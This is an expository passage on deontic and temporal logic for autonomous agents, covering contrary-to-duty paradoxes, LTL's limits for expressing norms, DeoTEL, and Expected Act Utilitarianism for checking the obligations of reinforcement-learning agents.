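We might hope to keep the duty itself in view by adding a proposition that means "a violation has occurred". The logician Alan Ross Anderson used this idea to define obligation, around the same time as Stig Kanger, whose definition in terms of "all normative demands are met" appeared in an earlier section. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Anderson's system has a constant s, meaning that somebody has violated a norm. Its definition of obligation is:

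Op = □(¬p → s)

So p is obligatory if the absence of p necessarily implies a violation. The axiom ¬□s means that a violation is not inevitable. If s is the negation of Kanger's constant, the two definitions are equivalent.

The axiom implies that whatever is obligatory is possible. Since a violation is not inevitable, s is false in some possible world. If p is obligatory, s is true in every possible world where p is false. So p must be true in the world where s is false, which means p is possible.

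The definition may be circular as an explanation of what obligation is, because a violation seems to be just a broken obligation. Anderson originally read s as "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction", which avoids the circle unless liability itself means that punishment is permissible. But it is not obvious that we have a duty only because we would be liable to punishment for neglecting it. We don't need to settle this to use s formally.

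Suppose we add a proposition *violation* to the labels of an LTL model. We can then write many useful formulas:

- G¬*violation*: nobody ever violates a norm.
- G(*violation* → F *fine*): a fine is imposed with or after every violation.
- G((¬*order* ∧ *medical*) → *violation*): whenever the company collects medical information without a court order, this is a violation.

The last formula resembles Anderson's definition, with G in place of □. The resemblance is misleading if we use the formula as a claim about a single path, because it is true on any path where the company never collects medical information, even if no law forbids this. As a claim about a whole system, the formula comes closer to Anderson's definition, because it then covers every state the system can reach.

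With the new label, LTL can express that every forbidden act is a violation, but it still cannot express that some act is permissible. In Anderson's logic, p is permissible if p is possible without a violation, or ◇(p ∧ ¬s). The counterpart in a transition system is that a state with p and without *violation* is reachable, and by the deletion argument, no LTL formula expresses reachability. For the same reason, LTL cannot express that a violation is avoidable, which the axiom ¬□s guarantees.

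This affects how we judge an agent. Suppose a clinic's old software automatically records every patient's details, which is against the law, while its new software lets the receptionist choose whether to record them. On a day when the receptionist records the details, the path through the new system can have the same labels as the path through the old one, so every LTL formula has the same truth value on both paths. But the receptionist could have complied with the law only with the new software. The CTL* formula EG¬*violation*, "there is a path without any violation", is true of the new system at the start of the day and false of the old one. As with the left lane, an engineer using LTL could learn this only from a failed check, by finding that the new system does not satisfy F *violation*.

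### Where the violations come from

A label such as *violation* has no special status in LTL. If we rename it *raining* in the model and in all the formulas, every formula keeps its truth value. As with the parcel van, we have to decide outside the logic which states get the label.

The survey of norms in Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) describes one way to make these decisions explicit. "Counts-as" rules connect ordinary facts with institutional ones. For example, returning a library book late counts as a violation, and a further rule can connect the violation with a fine. If a norm has a deadline, identifying a violation may require knowing not only the current facts but also whether the duty came into force earlier and whether the agent has fulfilled it since. The survey expresses such conditions in LTL extended with past operators. Once a norm has been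 specified, LTL can therefore define exactly when it is violated.

A single label also records too little about violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) discusses people who drop litter in a square. The label *violation* alone does not show who broke which norm. If a person drops a second can before anyone has dealt with the first, the label does not change, because the square is already in violation. Earlier researchers numbered violations by norm, but still could not record two violations of the same norm.

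Mellema and Dignum therefore record the norm, the agent and the time of each violation. They define these records in CTL* with operators for the past and for clock times. They also use a stit operator, so that an agent is in violation only if it is responsible for what it did or failed to do. They simplify this operator by leaving out what agents are able to do, and they admit that their treatment of causes is preliminary. Their definition of obligation also implies, oddly, that a tenant has no obligation to pay the rent for June until he has paid for May or missed the deadline for May.

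We could copy part of this into LTL by using a separate proposition for each combination of agent and norm, but agency is harder to copy. Neufeld describes a driver who ought to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. If the labels record only whether the other car is swerving, we might describe sounding the horn by its intended effect, *swerve* ∧ X¬*swerve*. But this formula is also true if the other driver corrects course unprompted, and false if the driver sounds the horn and the other car keeps swerving. A label for the horn would solve this problem, but we still could not tell whether sounding the horn guaranteed that the other car moved back, since this depends on what else could have happened after the same action.

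Unlike Anderson, Rong and Ding do not reduce obligation to other features of the model. Somebody still has to supply the list of allowed actions, but their logic treats the list differently from facts such as rain, because only the obligation operator depends on it.

### Requirements and predictions

Suppose a traffic researcher writes G(*red* → *stop*) as a prediction about drivers in a small town, and a car maker writes the same formula as a requirement on a new car. Then a driver in the town runs a red light, and so does the car on a test track. The researcher has to give up the prediction, but the car maker keeps the formula and repairs the car.

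The formula has the same truth conditions for the car maker and the researcher, and on that morning it is false for both. Only the car maker has decided to treat paths on which the formula is false as failures of the car, and this decision makes the formula a requirement. No change to the formula would have the same effect. Even if the car maker adds *violation* to it, the researcher can still use the new formula to predict how often drivers break the law.

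The same applies to the formulas for the Privacy Act, which don't determine how they are used. As noted in the Journal of Applied Logics, LTL can define the runs that obey a norm or the runs that violate it, since each formula is the negation of the other. A compliance officer might test whether all of a company's procedures satisfy the formula for obedient runs. An investigator might search the company's records for a run that satisfies the formula for violations. Someone training staff to recognise offences could build a simulation in which every run satisfies the formula for violations.

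The survey distinguishes two ways to enforce a requirement: regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and sanctions, which respond to them afterwards. If the car maker installs a device that always stops the car at a red light, every remaining path satisfies G(*red* → *stop*). The formula then correctly describes what the car does, and also what it must do in the sense of having no alternative. If the car maker instead records each offence and repairs the car, some paths still violate the formula, which remains a standard the car can fail to meet.

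The designer must also choose how strict the formula should be. Requiring full compliance with the Privacy Act rules out every illegal collection of information, including those the company would put right. If the designer also accepts weak compliance, the requirement becomes G(¬*order* → (¬*medical* ∧ (*personal* → F *destroy*))). A company can satisfy this formula by illegally collecting personal information every day and destroying it every night. Legally, this is worse than not collecting the information at all, but the formula is true in both cases and does not rank one above the other.

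## What should an agent do once it has broken an obligation?

The fictional Privacy Act excuses a company that has illegally collected personal information if it destroys the information unread, but not if it keeps it. The duty to destroy the information is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has violated another duty, the primary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt a friend, you should apologise, and if you don't return a library book by the due date, you must pay a fine. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such obligations in the European Union's AI Act, including some that apply when a system or body loses a property it used to have.

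### Gentle murder

James Forrester published a famous example in 1984. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does murder him, he ought to do it gently. The two rules seem consistent. Suppose, however, that Smith does murder Jones. Let k be "Smith murders Jones" and g be "Smith murders Jones gently". Standard Deontic Logic (SDL) then produces a contradiction:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones, so O¬k.
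2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently, so k → Og. Since k is true, Og follows.
3. A gentle murder is a murder, so g implies k. In SDL, Og then implies Ok.
4. O¬k and Ok cannot both be true in SDL, because one of its axioms rules out conflicting obligations.

None of these steps involves time, so the difficulty is not specific to LTL. The derivation needs three principles: that a conditional duty becomes unconditional when its condition is true, that whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory, and that obligations never conflict.

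Philosophers already knew of similar puzzles. In one, a son ought to visit his sick father, so SDL implies that the father ought to be sick. The usual reply is that "ought" applies to the visit and not to the sickness. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) explains that Forrester thought the word "gently" blocks this reply, because it describes how Smith commits the murder, and we cannot apply "ought" to the gentleness and leave out the murder. Joaquin agrees that the usual reply fails as it stands, but argues that the paradox is ill-formulated.

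### Chisholm's neighbour

Roderick Chisholm had described an older puzzle in 1963. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, give it in four sentences:

- You ought to help your neighbour.
- If you help your neighbour, you should tell them.
- If you don't help your neighbour, you shouldn't tell them.
- You don't help your neighbour.

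These sentences are consistent, none of them follows from the others, and together they suggest that you should not tell your neighbour you are coming. Let h be "you help" and t be "you tell them". A natural translation into SDL is Oh, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t and ¬h. The first two formulas imply Ot, and the last two imply O¬t, so the set is inconsistent.

We can avoid the contradiction by moving the operator in one of the conditionals, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, for a similar example, that the new formula is then redundant. If we write "if you help, you should tell them" as h → Ot, the formula follows from ¬h, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If we instead write "if you don't help, you shouldn't tell them" as O(¬h → ¬t), the formula follows from Oh. But O(¬h → t) also follows from Oh, so this translation gives someone who stays at home no guidance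 on whether to tell them.

Another response is to drop the axiom that rules out conflicts. SDL then allows both Ot and O¬t, but it still makes whatever follows from obligations obligatory. Since every sentence follows from t and ¬t together, everything becomes obligatory. SDL also combines duties that do not belong together, even when they do not directly conflict. Suppose Mia ought to return the car by noon, fails to do so, and ought to apologise for being late. SDL implies that she ought to return the car on time *and* apologise for being late, which philosophers call the pragmatic oddity.

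### Ranking the options that remain

SDL sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every world in which you fail to help your neighbour is unacceptable, so SDL cannot treat some of these worlds as better than others. A common solution is to rank the worlds and introduce a conditional operator, O(p/q), which means "given q, it is obligatory that p". It is true when p is true in all the best worlds where q is true. In Chisholm's example, the best worlds are those in which you tell your neighbour you are coming and then help. Not helping is worse, and saying you are coming and then not helping is worse still. Given that you help, you should tell your neighbour you are coming, and given that you don't help, you should not tell them that. Both conditional duties hold, and neither contradicts the duty to help.

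Horty's logic has a similar operator for what an agent ought to do given B. We ignore the histories on which B is false and look for the actions that are optimal on the remaining histories. Suppose Smith can spare Jones (worth 10), kill him gently (worth 2) or kill him cruelly (worth 0). Sparing Jones is the only optimal action, so Smith ought not to kill him. Given that Smith kills Jones, we ignore the histories on which he spares him. Killing gently is then optimal, so Smith ought to kill him gently. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use this operator to formalise an RSS rule that a car should not wait for a perfect gap, given that it wants to change lanes.

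Forrester's contradiction does not arise, because step 2 fails. Even on the history where Smith kills Jones, he has no unconditional duty to kill gently, since he could have spared Jones. If Smith has already given Jones a fatal poison and can only choose how painful the death will be, he has an unconditional duty to make it gentle. But the duty not to kill no longer applies, because Smith cannot fulfil it. In Horty's logic he also ought to see to it that Jones dies, but only in the trivial sense in which every inevitable result is obligatory.

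In 2002, Carmo and Jones instead proposed separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. Once Mia has decided to keep the car, she ideally ought to return it on time and not apologise, but she actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that Mia could not act on both duties. It suggests that the duties are of the same kind but apply at different times.

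### A car in the oncoming lane

An example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas shows how one duty can replace another over time. A car is behind a slower one and can either stay there or pull out into the oncoming lane. If it pulls out, it can then either move back into its own lane, which may take up to two steps, or remain where it is and hit an oncoming car. They rank staying behind above every history in which the car pulls out, and moving back above remaining in the oncoming lane. Here are some illustrative values that fit this ranking:

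| History | First action | What happens next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | stay behind | The car follows the slower one | 10 |
| h₂ | pull out | It moves back at once | 6 |
| h₃ | pull out | It moves back after one step | 5 |
| h₄ | pull out | It moves back after two steps | 4 |
| h₅ | pull out | It remains in the oncoming lane and crashes | 0 |

Before the car pulls out, staying behind is the only optimal action, so the car ought not to pull out. If it does so anyway, history h₁ is no longer open, and the car must choose between moving back, worth at least 4, and remaining, worth 0. It therefore ought to move back within two steps. This duty follows from the same values as the one the car broke, so nobody had to write a separate rule for cars that have pulled out.

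Now consider a designer who uses LTL. The rule against pulling out is G ¬*oncoming*, where *oncoming* means that the car is in the oncoming lane. Once the car has pulled out, this formula is false on h₂, h₃, h₄ and h₅ alike, so it gives no reason to prefer moving back to crashing. The designer has to add a rule such as:

G(*oncoming* → (*back* ∨ X *back* ∨ XX *back*))

Here *back* means that the car moves back into its lane. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also consider requiring, in both situations, that there is a path on which the car changes lanes after one or two steps. They find this too permissive before the car pulls out, because the car should not change lanes at all. They find it too restrictive afterwards, because the car may then move back at once.

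The designer of the stit model also has to supply the values, but one ranking of histories determines the car's duties at every moment in the model, whereas an LTL designer has to foresee each violation and write a rule for it. But as with the broken-down van, the duty disappears if neither action dominates the other, for example if moving back had even a tiny chance of causing a worse crash.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later checked a contrary-to-duty obligation in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They forced the agent to break its primary duty, then computed what it ought to do from the resulting state.

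### Why one formula is not enough

Suppose a designer using LTL requires both that the car never be in the oncoming lane and that it move back if it is. The second formula then makes no difference, because any car that satisfies the first satisfies the second automatically. If she requires only the second, the car may pull out any number of times, as long as it moves back each time.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. They call a path fully compliant with a set of norms if it violates none of them. A path is weakly compliant if, for each norm it violates, it complies with a contrary-to-duty norm that applies to that violation. Their two propositions are about a primary duty and a secondary duty that comes into force when somebody breaks the primary one:

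- **If we require full compliance, the secondary duty is redundant.** A fully compliant path never breaks the primary duty, so the secondary duty never comes into force and the path cannot violate it. Removing the secondary duty therefore does not change which paths are fully compliant.
- **If we require only weak compliance, the primary duty is redundant.** A weakly compliant path must comply with the secondary duty, since no other norm makes up for breaking it. Conversely, if a path complies with the secondary duty, breaking the primary duty does not stop it from being weakly compliant. Removing the primary duty therefore does not change which paths are weakly compliant.

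The propositions assume that no other norms conflict with these two duties. The proposition about weak compliance also assumes that no other norm depends on the primary duty being in force, and that the secondary duty has no contrary-to-duty norm of its own.

Gentle murder illustrates both results:

| Path | Obeys "don't kill" | Obeys "if you kill, kill gently" | Fully compliant with both | Weakly compliant with both |
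|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith kills nobody | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smith kills gently | no | yes | no | yes |
| Smith kills cruelly | no | no | no | no |

Full compliance has the same column as "don't kill", and weak compliance has the same column as "if you kill, kill gently". Neufeld and colleagues accept weak compliance as a standard for the Privacy Act, where the law offers compensation, but reject it for gentle murder because the rule about killing gently should not permit killing.

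We want to rank the table's three kinds of path from best to worst, but an LTL formula can only divide them into two groups. More expressive languages have the same problem if they only sort paths into compliant and non-compliant. Neufeld and colleagues mention an extension of LTL, linear dynamic logic over finite traces, that expresses weak compliance naturally. But a formula for weak compliance would still put the gentle killer in the same group as someone who kills nobody.

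We could first look for a path that satisfies the LTL formula G ¬*kill*, and accept one that satisfies another LTL formula, G(*kill* → *gentle*), only if no path satisfies the first. This would give the right result, but neither formula specifies the order. Neufeld and colleagues hope to train agents similarly, to aim for full compliance and fall back on weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely.

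### Turning rules about actions into LTL

The program that Neufeld and colleagues use to turn norms into LTL looks for combinations of labels that violate a norm. The labels describe only states, but many norms are about actions. For example, a car ought to stop at a red light. The labels in a state include the red light but not what the car does, so the program cannot derive that the car stops. It would mark every state with a red light as bad and require the car never to reach one.

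An extended version of the program therefore tries each action in each combination of labels. If an action would fulfil every duty in a state marked as bad, the program removes the mark and requires the action instead. If an action would break a duty in an unmarked state, the program forbids the action. The program's LTL formulas describe an action by the labels that are true before and after it, as the formula for sounding the horn did in the previous section.

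The extended version must run the theorem prover for every action in each combination of labels, so the computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of labels.

### The merchant in the forest

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a game they created. A merchant crosses a forest, represented as a grid, to reach a market on the other side. It receives rewards for cutting wood from trees and ore from rocks, for picking them up and for delivering them to the market. In dangerous areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape.

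They compared the paths allowed by the LTL formulas with the behaviour of an agent under a "normative supervisor". This program uses defeasible deontic logic during the game to remove any action that would immediately break a norm. If every available action would break one, it allows only the lesser evils.

One limitation of the test is that the environment was deterministic, so an attempt to escape always failed. Another is that Neufeld and colleagues chose the best path for each LTL formula by hand from the paths that satisfied it, because the software for training an agent under LTL constraints was still in development. The results therefore show what the formulas allow but don't show what an agent would learn from them.

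One set of norms required the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counted as deforestation, but the merchant had permission to do so if it was not already carrying any. The program produced this formula:

G((*at wood* ∧ *has wood*) → ¬(*at wood* ∧ X *at collected*))

Here *at collected* is true just after the merchant picks something up. The formula forbids a merchant with wood from picking up more. The best path that satisfied the formula matched the supervised agent's route, and the merchant arrived with exactly one piece of wood. The merchant still cut wood it was not allowed to pick up, because cutting earned a reward.

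In a stricter version, cutting down a tree also counted as deforestation, except when the merchant was allowed to pick up wood. The best path again matched the supervised agent's route, and the merchant cut wood from only one tree. But the formula describes cutting as being at a tree now and at loose wood in the next step. If the forest already contained loose wood in a cell next to a tree, a merchant with wood could satisfy this description by walking from the tree to the loose wood. The formula would forbid this walk, even though no norm does.

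The other set of norms, for a "pacifist" merchant, contained a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant ought to avoid dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it ought to negotiate by handing over its goods. The map had two dangerous areas, and the merchant had to enter at least one to reach the market.

- **Full compliance.** The program's output was equivalent to G ¬*at danger*. The merchant could not leave its home area, because every way out eventually led into danger.
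- **Weak compliance.** Neufeld and colleagues removed the duty to avoid danger and ran the program again. The new formula required the merchant to hand over its goods whenever it was in danger, but did not discourage it from going there. The best path led through both dangerous areas.
- **The supervisor.** The supervised agent behaved as intended. It kept out of danger when it had a choice, and gave up its goods when it had none.

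A designer who studied the map could get the same result in LTL by forbidding only the area the merchant can avoid and requiring it to negotiate in the other, but this works only for that map. If a landslide blocked the safe route, the merchant would be stuck at home again. The designer wants the merchant to avoid danger *if possible*. Whether that is possible depends on the other paths through the forest, so LTL cannot express the condition.

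The supervisor has drawbacks too. Running the theorem prover while the agent acts takes time. The supervisor also checks only for immediate violations, so it does not help the agent plan ahead. If the safe route branched off several steps before the bandits, the merchant could walk past the turning without breaking a norm and then have no way to avoid the bandits.

### Richer temporal logics

Claßen and Delgrande show that a linear-time logic can handle contrary-to-duty obligations if we add a ranking. In their logic, as in LTL, a formula is true or false of a single course of events. Earlier researchers had added a numbered violation label for each norm. A designer then had to decide which combinations of violations were worse, and the number of combinations grew exponentially. Claßen and Delgrande instead compute the ranking from the norms.

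For Chisholm's example they use three rules: help; if you are going to help, tell your neighbour first; if you are not going to help, don't tell them first. The courses of action that satisfy all three have rank 0, the best. In these courses you always help, so the rule for people who don't help never applies. The method now keeps only that rule, and gives rank 1 to the other courses that satisfy it. Whatever remains has rank 2:

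| Course of action | Rank |
|---|---|
| Tell your neighbour, then help | 0 |
| Say nothing, then help | 1 |
| Say nothing, then don't help | 1 |
| Tell your neighbour, then don't help | 2 |

The ranking correctly makes a false promise worse than staying silently at home. But it gives the same rank to someone who helps unannounced and someone who does not help at all, although only the first has fulfilled the main duty. Over longer periods, Claßen and Delgrande add up the ranks of each step, so an agent can never undo a bad act.

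Other logicians add duties to the temporal logic itself. *Governing Governance* (2017) explains that a common method is to combine a deontic logic with LTL, a branching-time logic or a logic of action. A recent example is DeoTEL, which Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues built from a version of LTL in which rules can have exceptions (*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, 2025). Each point on a path in DeoTEL contains both facts and duties.

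DeoTEL avoids Forrester's contradiction by weakening the axiom against conflicts. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden at a given moment, provided the path records whether the agent performs it. One of the two duties is then violated. On a path where Smith kills Jones, DeoTEL implies that at that moment he both ought to kill Jones and ought not to, but this does not make everything else obligatory as it would in SDL. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, however, that a solution should not produce dilemmas of this kind, and Horty's conditional operator does not produce one here.

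DeoTEL is better suited to duties that last. Soldà and colleagues give the example of a person who tests positive during a pandemic and ought to stay in quarantine until they test negative. They represent this with a "repeater", a proposition that renews the duty at each step until the deadline, so the duty continues even after the person has broken it. A further rule can require someone who leaves quarantine to pay a fine by the end of the month. Others can cancel the quarantine when the lockdown ends or permit people to leave in an emergency.

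Under another rule, a person who is in quarantine when they test positive must report it before the negative test. But they must not report while breaking quarantine. Someone who delays the report and has left quarantine by the negative test therefore has a duty to report and a duty not to. DeoTEL can represent this conflict without contradiction, as long as the path records whether the person reports.

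Checking whether a set of DeoTEL rules has a model can require memory that grows exponentially with the length of the rules. Soldà and colleagues also identify a simpler part of the logic, which covers all their examples, and prove that a program can translate it into LTL without making it much longer. The translation adds propositions, such as one that means "quarantine is obligatory", so that LTL can track which duties are in force and which have been broken. This is compatible with the value-swap argument, which applies only when the propositions do not already record the norms.

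In 2025, Soldà and colleagues had not yet implemented DeoTEL, and they had considered only a single agent. The logic also has no operator for what the agent is able to do. If a fire forces someone out of quarantine, DeoTEL counts their departure as a violation, just as if they had left by choice, unless somebody has written a rule that permits leaving in an emergency.

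## What should an agent do when its goals come from a reward?

DeoTEL works with written rules, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have only the numbers it collects as reward. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), a logic for Markov decision processes (MDPs) that derives obligations from those numbers. "Utilitarianism" refers only to EAU's use of a utility, or value, for each history, so the logic does not commit anyone to a moral theory.

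### From an MDP to a tree of choices

An MDP has a set of states that an agent may visit again and again, whereas stit logic needs a tree in which every moment has a single past. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas obtain the tree by unrolling the MDP from its initial state:

- Each visit to a state becomes a separate moment.
- Each complete run of the MDP becomes a history.
- Each action in a state becomes an action at every moment that stands for that state.
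- The probability of each transition becomes the probability of the corresponding step in the tree.
- The value of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward counts 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later and 0.81 times as much if it comes two steps later.

EAU ranks actions by their quality, Q. For an action K at a moment m, the formula is:

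Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × max Q(K′)

The sum is over the moments m′ that may come directly after K, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available at m′. Once no later choice affects the value, Q(K) is the expected value of the histories in K. An action is optimal if no other available action has a higher quality. The definition of "ought" has the same form as in Horty's logic, except that EAU uses expected value instead of dominance. ⊙[α cstit: A] is true at m/h when every optimal action at m guarantees A.

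Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the optimal actions in the tree are the Bellman-optimal actions of the MDP, which are the ones that reinforcement learning algorithms look for. Those algorithms usually add up rewards step by step, using this formula:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × (R(m′) + γ max Q(K′))

Here R(m′) is the reward for reaching m′. The two formulas can give different numbers, but they rank the actions at a moment m in the same order. All histories through m have the same past, so the rewards before m add the same amount to each history's total, and the discounting up to m multiplies all later rewards by the same factor.

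For the car behind the slow lorry, with γ = 0.9, the open road gives a reward of 3 at every step, worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30 in total, and the roadside gives nothing. Pulling out succeeds with probability 0.9, so its quality is 0.9 × 30 = 27. Staying for one step and then pulling out is worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, and staying forever is worth only 10. Pulling out is therefore the only optimal action, so the car ought to pull out. Under dominance the car would not have this duty, because pulling out may leave it at the roadside, which is worse than staying.

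EAU expresses the car's 90 per cent chance of reaching open road in Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), a branching-time logic that uses bounds on probability in place of "on some path" and "on every path". The formula P≥0.9[F *clear*] means that the car eventually reaches open road with probability at least 0.9. The car's duty is then ⊙[car cstit: P≥0.9[F *clear*]].

Expected values also change what the logic implies about gambling. In Horty's five-dollar bet, betting on a fair coin and declining have the same expected value, so neither is obligatory. But if the coin favours the gambler even slightly, the gambler ought to bet. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe one policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. We might prefer the reliable one, but in EAU the agent ought to gamble, because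 the gamble has an expected value of 5.5.

A designer cannot in general correct this by adjusting the rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if two ordinary reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, the totals under one are a scaled and shifted copy of the totals under the other. Both therefore make the agent equally willing to gamble. EAU is more flexible because a value function can assign any number to a whole history. If we replace each total by its square root, the reliable policy is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. The agent then ought to choose the reliable policy, but the optimal actions in the tree are no longer those of the original MDP.

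### A worked example

An earlier section mentioned a published example in which changing one value changes an obligation. An agent first chooses between K₁ and K₂. If it takes K₁, it then chooses between K₃ and K₄. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the five histories these values:

| History | Actions | Probability, given the actions | What is true | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | K₁, then K₃ | 1 | A | 7 |
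| h₂ | K₁, then K₄ | 0.7 | B and H | 8 |
| h₃ | K₁, then K₄ | 0.3 | B | 4 |
| h₄ | K₂ | 0.5 | B and H | 10 |
| h₅ | K₂ | 0.5 | B | 5 |

We can derive the agent's obligation by starting with the later choice:

1. K₃ leads to h₁ for certain, so Q(K₃) = 7.
2. Q(K₄) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8.
3. K₁ leads for certain to the choice between K₃ and K₄, so Q(K₁) is the larger of 7 and 6.8, which is 7.
4. Q(K₂) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.
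5. K₂ is therefore the only optimal action at the first moment. B is true on both its histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B.

The agent has a duty to ensure at least a 50 per cent chance of H, but no duty to see to it that H, because H is false on h₅. If the agent takes K₁ anyway, its obligations change. At the second moment K₃ is optimal, so the agent then ought to see to it that A.

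### Obligations that depend on a plan

If the value of h₁ rises from 7 to 10, Q(K₃) and Q(K₁) both become 10, so K₁ is the only optimal first action. An agent that always acts optimally will take K₁ and then K₃, and A will be true. But the agent has no duty at the first moment to see to it that A, because K₁ alone does not guarantee A. After K₁, the agent could still take K₄.

In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added two operators for whole policies, following a similar idea of Horty's:

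- [α s-stit: A] is true at m/h when α has a policy that guarantees A from m onwards and h is one of the histories that the policy allows.
- ⊙[α s-stit: A] is true at m/h when every optimal policy guarantees A from m onwards.

A policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions at every moment. If h₁ is worth 10, the only optimal policy is K₁ followed by K₃, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A. If h₁ is worth 7, that policy is not optimal. The agent can still ensure A by following it, but has no obligation to do so.

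The older operator is inconsistent about the future. It gives K₁ a quality of 10 on the assumption that the agent will then take K₃, but it does not use this assumption to determine what K₁ guarantees. If the agent takes K₄ instead, it can expect only 6.8, less than the 7.5 it could have had from K₂. So K₁ is the better choice only if the agent then takes K₃. The strategic operator uses that assumption throughout.

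The same operator applies to the man who owes ten dollars and will not meet his creditor until midnight. Keeping the money and then paying is worth 10, while betting it on a fair coin is worth at most 5, so at six o'clock he has a strategic obligation to ensure that he pays. He also ought to keep the money, and he breaks that duty by betting.

### Three checks on one agent

An engineer with an MDP and a trained agent can now run three different checks:

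- **What the agent does.** Fix the agent's actual policy. The MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state, so we can compute the probability that the agent reaches open road, for example.
- **What the agent can do.** Keep every action, and compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy gives. If the highest meets a threshold, some policy meets it. If the lowest does, every policy does.
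- **What the agent should do.** Compute the optimal policy, delete all other actions, and check the Markov chain that remains.

Suppose that the car behind the lorry has learned to stay where it is. The checks give these probabilities:

| | Car's own policy | Lowest for any policy | Highest for any policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F *clear* (it reaches open road) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
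| G ¬*shoulder* (it never breaks down) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The car could be certain of avoiding a breakdown, but judged by its rewards, it should accept a 10 per cent risk. As in Horty's logic, side effects of the optimal choice are obligatory, so the car is obliged to ensure at least a 10 per cent chance of breaking down.

The table uses the same two LTL formulas in every column. The columns differ because each check considers different policies, and only the last check uses the rewards to select one. Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024), in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the same point about PCTL, which they consider inadequate for distinguishing what should be the case from what is. PCTL's probability bounds describe what happens in a given model, but do not show whether that model came from the agent's actual policy or the optimal one.

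### Running the checks by computer

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have written programs for both kinds of obligation. The 2022 program finds the optimal first actions. For each one, it builds a model in which that is the only first action available, then checks the PCTL formula with an existing tool called PRISM. The 2024 program, for strategic obligations, deletes every action outside the optimal policy and passes the remaining model to another tool, Storm.

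They tested the later program on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. An approximate model had 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. They checked 20 formulas, such as one requiring at least a 10 per cent chance that the pole's angle always stays in the middle fifth of its range. For the seven formulas whose times they report, checking whether the agent had the strategic obligation took about 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor.

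It took longer, about 47 to 63 seconds, to check whether the agent had some policy that ensured the same result. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas think obligations are quicker to check because fixing the optimal policy leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions. The test shows that the method is fast enough for fairly large models, but the formulas tested concern angles and positions and have no ethical content.

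The program also checks only one optimal policy, although an agent has a strategic obligation only if *every* optimal policy guarantees the result. Suppose a delivery robot has two equally good routes, one of which passes a school. If the program picks the route that doesn't, it will report a duty to avoid the school, although the robot has no such duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention that the program could be changed to check all the optimal policies.

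### Finding the obligations worth reading

A designer has to think of a formula before checking it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a nurse robot whose designer checks that it ought to help patients eventually, but might be surprised to learn that it also ought, with some probability, to speed away afterwards. Listing all the robot's obligations would not help, because even a low limit on formula length can allow more than 100,000 formulas, most of them trivial.

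Their 2022 paper therefore includes a tool that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. The designer rates a few formulas from 0 to 100. The tool builds a statistical model of the ratings, proposes a new formula, and updates the model after each new rating. It proposes only obligations that the agent has.

Four computer science graduate students who knew formal logic and MDPs tried the tool. The agent moved around a small grid with a goal, two walls and a cliff. Each move succeeded 70 per cent of the time and otherwise sent the agent in one of the other three directions. The students imagined that they had trained the agent as a black box, and judged whether its obligations matched their expectations. Each student rated 10 random obligations and then 20 that the tool proposed one at a time. Finally, each rated a mixture of 10 new obligations from the tool and 10 random ones.

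In the final round, the tool's obligations had an average rating of 66, compared with 12.5 for the random ones. Of the 20 formulas in the students' top quarters, 19 came from the tool. A typical random obligation was about the probability of remaining inside a wall, which the agent could never enter. One of the tool's obligations required at least a 60 per cent chance of visiting a particular square next to the start, which gave the student a clue to the agent's preferred route.

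Random formulas are a low standard for comparison, and only four students rated the formulas. The tool was also much better at separating interesting formulas from dull ones than at ranking the interesting ones. The correlation between its predictions and the students' ratings was 0.77 for all the formulas but only 0.16 for those the tool had generated. The study measured interest, so it does not show whether the tool would help a designer find a mistake in a reward function.

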